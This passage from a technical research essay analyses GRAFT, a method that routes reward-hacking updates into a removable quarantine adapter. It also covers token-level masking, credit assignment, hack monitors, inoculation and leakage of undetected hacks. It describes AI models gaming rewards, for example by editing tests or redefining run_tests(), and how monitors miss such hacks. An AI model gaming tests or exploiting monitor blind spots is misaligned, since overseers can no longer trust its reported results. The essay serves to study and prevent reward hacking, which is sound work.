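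With token-level routing, no single baseline for the group suits both filler and the point where an answer either edits the test or continues honestly. If filler appears unmasked in all eight answers of the earlier group, its credit cancels only when the eight advantages sum to zero. They do with the standard baseline, but with GRAFT's they sum to 4.62, so the shared weights learn to produce more filler. The standard baseline fails at the point where answers diverge. The shared weights receive credit there only from the honest continuations, which receive less reward than the group average, so the update makes honest continuations less likely.

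### The same episode as supervised data

If the same 200 tokens came from a fixed dataset, supervised fine-tuning would raise the probability of each one with a weight of 1/200, whatever reward the answer had earned. Masking the 20 edit tokens would again leave the shared adapter to train on the other 180, which carry 90 per cent of the weight and include the plan. The argument against a narrow mask is much the same in both kinds of training. One difference is that a supervised model that has learned to plan hacks can't add more plans to its dataset.

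Honest tokens in a hacking episode can also be more useful in supervised fine-tuning than in on-policy reinforcement learning. Recorded sessions often come from a stronger model, so if a Terminal Wrench session contains a correct command for configuring a server, the command can teach Qwen3-32B something even if the session ends in a hack. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model wrote the tokens itself, so the new information is in the advantage, which reflects the hack in a hacking episode. A hack in the arithmetic game by definition lacks a correct expression, so any honest work in it is a failed attempt, which GRPO would reinforce as if it had succeeded.

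Episode-level routing therefore seems to lose little in reinforcement learning when an episode is short and has a single reward at the end. It can lose more in supervised fine-tuning, where the discarded tokens may include good demonstrations.

### Filtering tokens in pretraining

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) directly compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens in pretraining, though they did not compare the two for routing. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related knowledge such as biology, and used classifiers to identify the medical documents or tokens.

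In models with 521 million parameters, the amount filtered ranged from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently did less damage to performance on biology than document filtering. The gap between the two methods was much larger in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

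Part of the reason is that documents are mixed, so a filter that works on whole documents must either discard a lot of harmless text to catch a short medical passage or let the passage through. The same is true of an agent's session with one bad command. But medical knowledge is largely contained in medical words, which a classifier can recognise, while the decision to hack may be in a sentence that looks like ordinary reasoning.

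Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a token. Loss masking stops the model from learning to predict the token but leaves it visible as context for later tokens. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder. The figure of 7,000 comes from removal, and they warn that loss masking may let the model build representations of the unwanted text from context. A token-level router for hacks would resemble loss masking, because the model's own edit has to stay in context for the rest of the answer to be coherent.

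### Credit for the decisive tokens

The example assumed that all tokens share the credit equally. A learned value function, a second model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer, would give each token its own credit. A token's advantage would then be the change that token makes to the predicted reward.

Suppose that, in the 200-token episode, the predicted reward is 0.3 until the model writes its plan, 0.95 after the plan, and 1 after the edit. The plan receives 0.65 of credit, the edit receives 0.05, and the other tokens receive none. A mask on the 20 edit tokens would now block only 7 per cent of the credit, compared with 10 per cent before. A mask that also covered the plan would block all of it without affecting the honest tokens. With better credit assignment, the mask's effect therefore depends more on whether it covers the tokens that receive the most credit.

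It would not help with undetected hacks, because the value function predicts the reward the environment gives, including reward for hacks. Credit would concentrate on the tokens that produce the hack, so the shared weights might learn the hack faster than they do from GRPO's signal, which is spread across all tokens.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews several of the many proposed ways to assign finer credit, including separate advantages for segments of an answer (SPO), token-level estimates without a value model (GRPO-λ), and a return to value functions (VAPO). *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen reward model to estimate whether reinforcing a token would raise the reward, and weights the tokens accordingly. The method outperformed GRPO in all four settings tested, across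 two model families. It preserves the sign and the average of the answer's advantage, so a rewarded hack would still carry an average credit of 1.155, distributed differently across its tokens.

*Using Experience Twice* (2026) describes a method that can change the total. It compares the probability of each token with and without a rubric in the prompt, and adds a multiple of the difference in log-probability to the GRPO advantage:

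$$
A^{\text{token}}_{t}=A^{\text{GRPO}}+\alpha\,\Delta_t .
$$

If the rubric described honest conduct, a hack's tokens could lose credit even in an episode that earned full reward. But like a penalty, this would favour hacks the rubric does not cover.

Finer-grained credit assignment also has drawbacks. Some methods estimate a token's value by sampling new continuations from the middle of an answer, and the extra computation grows with the number of points tested. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) cautions that the instability of fine-grained signals may outweigh their benefit in long training. Methods that need less computation can credit the wrong tokens. One gives extra credit where the model is uncertain, but *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can be uncertain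 about a word that affects only the style.

### Finding the tokens to mask

Applying a token mask in GRPO is simple. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) excludes the final answer from both the policy gradient and the KL penalty, and trains only on the reasoning. The method isn't meant to address reward hacking, and its masked tokens train no weights. The same mask could select tokens for a quarantine, though finding the right tokens is harder than applying the mask.

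*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models do this. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 recordings of AI agents working on machine learning research tasks. In 41 of them the agent hacked on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted a hack into a real recording and adjusted the later outputs to match. The median recording has 264 commands, and the median share of commands that are part of a hack is 0.6 per cent. A monitor reads the whole recording and lists the commands it considers hacks.

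The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, reached an $F_1$ score (which combines precision and recall with equal weight) of 64.88 out of 100. Every recording contained a hack, so the monitors only had to locate it. The correct answers include only commands, so even a monitor with a perfect score might not identify the reasoning in which the agent planned the hack.

A mistake in locating a hack does more harm when the mask is narrow. Suppose a monitor flags every hacking episode but finds the right tokens in only two thirds of them. By the formula used for the recall experiment, with a recall of 2/3, a narrow mask would let about 17 per cent of the update from the hacking tokens reach the shared weights, while episode-level routing would let none through.

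Monitors that read a model's internal activations can score every token, but those scores do not necessarily locate the hack. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor on coding sessions by Qwen3-8B, with one label per session. One of its components averages the eight highest token scores in the final turn. Combined with features of the finished code, the monitor ranked a hacking session above an honest one on the same problem 99.7 per cent of the time. Using the monitor's scores as a penalty in GRPO cut cheating from 82–91 per cent of passing solutions to 1–5 per cent. But eight suspicious tokens anywhere in the final turn can produce a high score, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how close the signal comes to the start of the shortcut.

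The hack may not have a clear start. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of hacking often appear in the activations before they appear in the output, and persist throughout the reasoning. A mask that followed these signals could cover most of the answer and so be much the same as an episode mask.

### Long sessions with one bad step

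Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments are all single-turn, so a flagged episode contains little of value besides the hack. But an agent may work for hours and hack once. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 recordings selected from more than 31,000 public agent runs and found hacking in 314. The median first attempt came 60 per cent of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76 per cent. In a session of 264 commands, a first attempt at the median point would follow about 158 other commands, and an episode mask would keep all of those commands from training the shared weights.

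The loss grows with the length of the session. As a simple illustration, suppose each command has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being a hack. A session of 264 commands would then be free of hacks with probability

$$
0.995^{264}\approx 0.27.
$$

Although 99.5 per cent of the commands are honest, a perfect monitor would flag 73 per cent of the sessions. False alarms add up in the same way. If the monitor wrongly flagged one honest command in 1,000, it would flag 23 per cent of entirely honest sessions of this length.

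Masking only the part of an episode after the first hacking attempt would spare the earlier commands, but these can include preparation for the hack. Belenky and colleagues deleted the actions of recorded sessions one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed a hack detector's score. In hacking sessions, about 54 per cent of the total change came from actions in the first fifth of the session. The agent typically inspected the verifier and the tests, then exploited them. Those agents had been told to hack, which may explain why they began so early. Honest agents also read tests, so masking every inspection would also remove useful behaviour.

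A narrower mask is most useful when an agent tries a hack, abandons it and then solves the task. Zheng and colleagues note that benchmarks disagree on whether to label such a session as reward hacking. Under episode-level routing, flagging the session discards an honest solution, and leaving it unflagged reinforces the attempted hack in the shared weights. Masking only the attempt would avoid both problems. For the correct LeetCode answers that redefined run_tests(), masking only the redefinition might likewise have kept the solutions and blocked the habit, though nobody has tested this.

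For agents, a natural unit between the token and the episode would be the step, meaning a single command and the reasoning before it. *DRACO* (2026) already assigns credit at this level in long sessions, replacing GRPO's single advantage with one for each step. Without such credit, 158 honest commands would get their advantage from a later hack, and masking only the hacking step would let this misleading signal reach the shared weights. If the environment also rewarded intermediate results that it could verify, the honest commands would have their own advantage, and the same mask would preserve the useful training signal from them.

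Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment gives little evidence of how useful such work is. Oracle filtering, the main comparison for GRAFT in that experiment, also discards whole hacking sessions, so the results don't show what the deployed model could have learned from the honest steps in them.

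## Why the model's own sampling can lower or raise leakage

The choice between masking whole episodes and masking single tokens matters only for hacks that the monitor flags. An undetected hack updates the shared weights under either mask. How much hacking those weights learn in one round of training is roughly a product,

$$
\text{leakage}\approx n\times g\times s,
$$

where $n$ is the number of undetected hacks the model samples, $g$ is how strongly training reinforces each one, and $s$ is the share of the resulting change that goes into the shared weights. Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations for GRAFT's low hack rates after ablation, and each concerns a different factor:

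| Explanation | Factor it lowers | How | Possible with fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-empted exploration | $n$ | The model already earns full reward from flagged hacks, so it has little to gain from other kinds | No |
| Inoculation | $g$ | The quarantine already makes undetected hacks likely, so training has less to change | Yes |
| Absorption | $s$ | The quarantine already has features for hacking, and the update strengthens those | Yes |

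### Flagged hacks that crowd out other hacks

A small model of training shows how pre-empted exploration could work. Suppose the model answers a prompt with a flagged hack (probability $p_D$), an undetected hack (probability $p_U$) or a failed attempt, and that training adjusts a separate logit, or score, for each. Both hacks earn 1 and a failure earns 0. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the policy-gradient formula gives

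$$
\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_D}{p_U}=(p_D-p_U)(1-\bar r),
$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The more common hack pulls further ahead, and the race slows as the average reward approaches 1.

In the arithmetic game, trivial tests were only slightly more common than constraint removal at the start. Both hacks earn more reward than failing, so in this simple model both become more common at first, and the lead was too small to keep constraint removal near its starting rate. Trivial tests probably also came to dominate because they are more reliable, since a model that removes the constraint check still has to find an expression that reaches the target.

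Undetected hacks started with a lead in both the swapped addition task and the object task. The formula fits GRAFT's failure in the addition task but not its success in the object task, where the larger bonus for flagged answers evidently outweighed that lead.

GRAFT's baseline seems to work against pre-emption, because it gives an undetected hack a larger advantage as flagged hacks spread. The shared weights still receive less pressure overall. If a fraction $u$ of answers are undetected hacks, a fraction $o$ are failures and the rest are flagged hacks, the expected push on the shared weights towards undetected hacks is

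$$
\frac{uo}{u+o}.
$$

With no flagged hacks and the other two kinds of response at 50 per cent each, the push is 0.25. With 90 per cent flagged hacks and the other two at 5 per cent each, it is 0.025. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the two figures to 0.50 and 0.11. The flagged hacks therefore reduce the push to less than a quarter of what it would be without them, even though each undetected hack counts for more.

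Pre-emption best explains the result of the arithmetic game, where undetected kinds of hack never became common. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain the results of the small tasks in which the model kept sampling undetected hacks, or of the Terminal Wrench experiment, where the dataset fixed the number of undetected hacks.

### Inoculation on fixed data

The idea of inoculation comes from inoculation prompting, which uses an instruction to misbehave during training only. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a theory in which the change in an unwanted trait, measured without the instruction, is

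$$
\Delta T=k\,(T^{*}-T_{\text{prompted}}).
$$

Here $T^{*}$ is the level of the trait that the training signal favours, $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level the instruction produces before training, and $k$ is the fraction of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Training leaves the trait unchanged if the instruction already produces the favoured level, and lowers it if the instruction produces more.

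*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of reward. When the instruction makes an answer more likely, it reduces that answer's implicit reward in proportion to the increase, and training only has to account for the remaining reward.

The theory predicts that instructions that bring out more of the trait should protect better, a prediction developers can check before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and protection in four comparisons. The protection can also block useful learning. In a toy experiment, an instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning playfulness and also empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. A quarantine could do similar harm if what its weights learn about hacking also helps with the honest task.

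In GRAFT, the quarantine replaces the instruction, so $T_{\text{prompted}}$ becomes the hack rate with the quarantine on. With this substitution, the theory agrees with the earlier calculation for Terminal Wrench, in which training pushed the shared weights away from hacking once the hack rate with the quarantine on was high enough.

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only in supervised fine-tuning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did the same in a separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, and were unsure whether the method would also work in reinforcement learning.

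### Inoculation when the model samples its own hacks

A two-action calculation suggests that inoculation may work differently in the two kinds of training. It is an inference from the training formulas, and Ward and colleagues neither make it nor test it. Suppose a model either hacks, with probability $p$, or fails, and let $z$ be the logit of $p$. Raising the probability of a recorded hack changes $z$ in proportion to

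$$
\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p .
$$

This is the supervised update, and it shrinks as the hack becomes more likely. In on-policy training, the model samples the hack with probability $p$. If a hack earns 1, a failure earns 0 and the baseline is $b$, the expected update is

$$
p(1-b)(1-p)+(1-p)(-b)(-p)=p(1-p).
$$

The baseline drops out. The result is largest at $p=0.5$ and equally small near 0 and near 1.

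GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of $G$ answers with $k$ hacks, the average update then works out as

$$
\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},
$$

which is the standard deviation itself. For very large groups, this approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table shows what happens to the update when a quarantine raises the probability of an undetected hack from 1 to 90 per cent:

| Kind of training | Update at $p=0.01$ | Update at $p=0.9$ | Change |
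|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, for each recorded hack | 0.99 | 0.10 | Falls to a tenth |
| On-policy, no normalisation | 0.0099 | 0.09 | Rises ninefold |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.037 | 0.26 | Rises sevenfold |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.099 | 0.30 | Rises threefold |

The head start that protects the shared weights in supervised training can make them learn faster in reinforcement learning. GRPO's normalisation reduces this effect but does not reverse it.

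Almost all of the increase comes from sampled failures, which training makes less likely. A single sampled hack changes the model less at a hack rate of 90 per cent than at 1 per cent. Without normalisation, and with the average reward as the baseline, all the sampled hacks together contribute $p(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the hack rate. This is about 0.01 at 1 per cent and 0.009 at 90 per cent. In a real task, making failures less likely can also make honest solutions more likely, so the two-action model probably overstates the leakage.

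A faster update also need not mean more learning in total, because updates slow again as $p$ approaches 1. Without normalisation, moving from 1 to 10 per cent takes exactly as long as moving from 90 to 99 per cent, and both raise the logit by 2.4. The model that started at 90 per cent has learned more until that point, when the other model overtakes it. By the time the model that started at 1 per cent reaches 99 per cent, its logit has risen by 9.2, compared with 3.2 for the model that started at 90 per cent. Inoculation could therefore raise leakage in a short run and lower it in a long one. The calculation does not explain why the deployed model's hack rate eventually fell in some of the small tasks, though the KL penalty or the penalised anchors might.

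Sampling from the model also changes the level of hacking that training favours, $T^{*}$. On fixed data, $T^{*}$ depends on the share of hacks in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, it is the level that earns the most reward, which is close to 100 per cent if hacking earns more than an honest attempt. Complete inoculation would then need a quarantine that produces a hack on every attempt.

Results with inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning are mixed. In the arithmetic game, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT when half the prompts allowed hacking, but not when all of them did. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a system prompt encouraging hacks during training suppressed hacking only partially and inconsistently. Average hack rates in four test conditions ranged from 23 to 45 per cent, with large variation around each average.

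### The share that the quarantine takes

Absorption needs the quarantine to take more than half of the update on an undetected hack. For the output weights of GRAFT's two adapters, plain gradient descent would give the shared adapter the fraction

$$
s=\frac{\|h_R\|^2}{\|h_R\|^2+\|h_F\|^2}
$$

of the resulting change in the output, where $h_R$ and $h_F$ are the activations of the shared and quarantined neurons on that hack. If the quarantined activations are three times as large, $s$ is 0.1.

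Adam probably weakens this effect, because it largely evens out constant differences in gradient size. In the extreme case where both adapters take equal steps, the quarantine's larger activations still give it more influence on the output, but $s$ rises from 0.1 to about 0.25.

The direct evidence for absorption is weak. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, Ward and colleagues did not see gradient norms differ strongly between adapters, though they give no figures. A norm over a whole adapter could hide a difference in the few neurons that respond to hacks, but large and general absorption should still have shown up.

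The comparison with inoculation adapters on Terminal Wrench is also hard to interpret. A frozen quarantine can't learn from unlabelled hacks, so the shared weights take the whole update and $s$ is 1. A trainable quarantine of equal influence lowers $s$ to 0.5 without any absorption. This halving might partly explain GRAFT's better result. Halving alone is not enough, because GRAFT without routing also splits every update between two adapters, and its deployed model still hacked on most of the tasks when asked.

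Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation and the localization seen in gradient routing may be related. Both require the quarantine's features to respond to undetected hacks, so both can appear in the same experiment. To separate them, an experimenter could pass undetected hacks from a finished run through the model. The probability that the pre-ablation model assigns to each hack would measure inoculation, and the change in output from updating one adapter at a time would measure absorption more directly than gradient norms do.

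### When leaked hacks multiply

In reinforcement learning, a hack that reaches the shared weights makes the pre-ablation model produce that hack more often, because the shared adapter is active during sampling. Each new undetected copy then trains the shared weights on the hack again.

Such growth can appear late. In the two-action calculation without normalisation, the hack rate takes about 3.6 times as long to rise from 1 to 10 per cent as from 10 to 90 per cent. A low rate of undetected hacks halfway through a run therefore gives little assurance that the rate will still be low at the end.

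In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide the largest set of measurements of this growth, though without a quarantine. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems with two loopholes, in 325 runs. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers are hacks. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt also moved the onset.

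Hacking began earlier when the model sampled more answers per prompt. GRPO's grouping may explain why. At a hack rate of 1 per cent, the chance that a group contains at least one hack is 15 per cent for a group of 16 and 47 per cent for a group of 64. By the formula for the average update, the expected push towards hacking rises from 0.037 to 0.067 between those two sizes. Deng and colleagues used groups of 16 to 64 answers.

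They also built a simulator that tracks the probability of correct answers, hacks and other answers for each prompt. One term amplifies or suppresses what the model already does on a prompt, and another adds changes that come from the rest of the batch. After fitting the simulator to 10 runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset in eight unseen set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent when they estimated it from five real runs of each set-up. This accuracy suggests that feedback between sampling and learning accounts for much of the timing, but does not prove that the simulated mechanism is correct.

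In the arithmetic game, the penalty runs used a higher learning rate than GRAFT's runs, which could have made constraint removal start earlier. GRAFT's runs may therefore have been too short to show whether pre-emption prevents undetected hacks or only delays them.

### When the quarantine hacks every time

Another feedback loop makes the downside of routing worse. The pre-ablation model can come to hack on every attempt, as in the harder version of the sorting task, leaving no honest answers for training to reinforce.

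The problem begins before hacking reaches 100 per cent. With GRAFT's baseline, the shared weights can learn from a group only if it contains at least two unflagged answers with different rewards. If the monitor flags 99 per cent of answers, only about 1 per cent of groups of 16 contain two or more unflagged answers. In the arithmetic game, the pre-ablation model's rate of trivial tests reached 38 per cent. At that rate, practically every group contains at least two unflagged answers.

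A conflict between protecting the shared weights and training them on hackable prompts limits inoculation. A quarantine that hacks on every attempt would protect the shared weights best, because $p(1-p)$ falls to zero when the hack rate $p$ is 1, but they would then learn nothing from those prompts. Prompts that don't allow hacking avoid this conflict if the model can recognise them, and anchor episodes avoid it by switching the quarantine off.

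### Monitor errors that change during training

A monitor's recall depends on which hacks the model produces, so recall can change a great deal during reinforcement learning even if the monitor stays the same. On a fixed dataset, recall is constant.

In the arithmetic game, the monitor's recall moved in opposite directions under the two methods. It was about 43 per cent on the primed model's hacks and fell to about zero under the penalty. Under GRAFT, trivial tests rose to as much as 38 per cent of answers before ablation. If the other kinds of hack stayed near their initial 2.8 per cent of answers, recall would have risen to about 93 per cent.

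Random errors cannot shift in this way, because a monitor that misses hacks at random misses the same share of every kind. This may help explain the advantage of random errors in Wong and colleagues' experiments, though those experiments used monitors to penalise or drop answers, not to route them.

Routing should be less sensitive to patterned errors, since it gives the model no incentive to move into a blind spot. But the quarantine must still generalise from other kinds of hack to those in the blind spot, and Ward and colleagues list failure to generalise as one way GRAFT can leave hacking in the deployed model. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules, so how GRAFT behaves with a language-model judge is unknown.

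Changes in the monitor's recall also make flag rates hard to interpret. A falling rate could mean that the model hacks less or that the monitor catches a smaller share of its hacks. To tell the difference, a developer would need to inspect a random sample of unflagged episodes throughout training.

### Who writes the episodes and who learns from them

In GRAFT's target episodes, the quarantine is active both when the model samples an answer and when training updates the weights. These are separate choices. Sampling determines which hacks appear, and the update determines how much the shared weights learn from them.

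| Quarantine during sampling | Quarantine during the update | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | GRAFT's target episodes |
| Off | Off | GRAFT's anchor episodes |
| Off | On | Recontextualization, with a prompt in place of the quarantine |
| On | Off | Not used in GRAFT; the deployed model would train directly on hacks that the quarantine helped to write |

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues published a method called recontextualization in 2025. As Ward and colleagues describe it, the model samples its answers under the ordinary prompt, and the inoculation prompt appears only in the update. Wichers and colleagues propose the same arrangement for using inoculation in reinforcement learning. Because the model doesn't see the inoculation prompt while it samples, the prompt cannot make it hack more often during sampling.

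Who writes the training answers can affect leakage even without a reward. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with inoculation prompts on data such as obvious lies. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. This effect was generally weaker, though still present, when the model was trained on its own answers. Because the training was supervised, the result is evidence that authorship matters but does not show what happens when a reward selects among the answers.

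No published experiment appears to have sampled with a removable quarantine off and then updated with it on. The two-action calculation suggests that the result would depend on details of the algorithm. Suppose the deployed model hacks with probability 0.01, and switching the quarantine on raises this to 0.9. The expected update towards hacking, without GRPO's normalisation, is then:

| How the update treats the sampled answers | Expected update |
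|---|---|
| As if the pre-ablation model had written them | 0.0099 |
| With a correction for the deployed model having written them | 0.09 |
| With the same correction and GRPO's clipping | 0 |

If the baseline is the average reward, treating the answers as the pre-ablation model's own gives the same update as having no quarantine, because two effects cancel exactly. The quarantine makes hacks likely, which reduces their reinforcement, but it also makes failures unlikely, and discouraging an unlikely failure moves the logit further. Correcting for which version of the model wrote the answers multiplies each answer's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions, which restores the on-policy value of $p(1-p)$ at $p = 0.9$. Clipping then removes the whole update, because the ratios are far outside GRPO's limits in the directions that it clips.

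If the quarantine were off during sampling, the deployed model would write its own training episodes, so a quarantine that hacks every time could no longer crowd out honest answers. But pre-emption would disappear, because the sampling model would no longer earn its reward from flagged hacks, and an undetected hack would stand out more. The quarantine would also have fewer hacks to learn from. If the deployed model rarely produced the kind of hack that the monitor catches, the quarantine would learn almost nothing, and training would be close to ordinary filtering.
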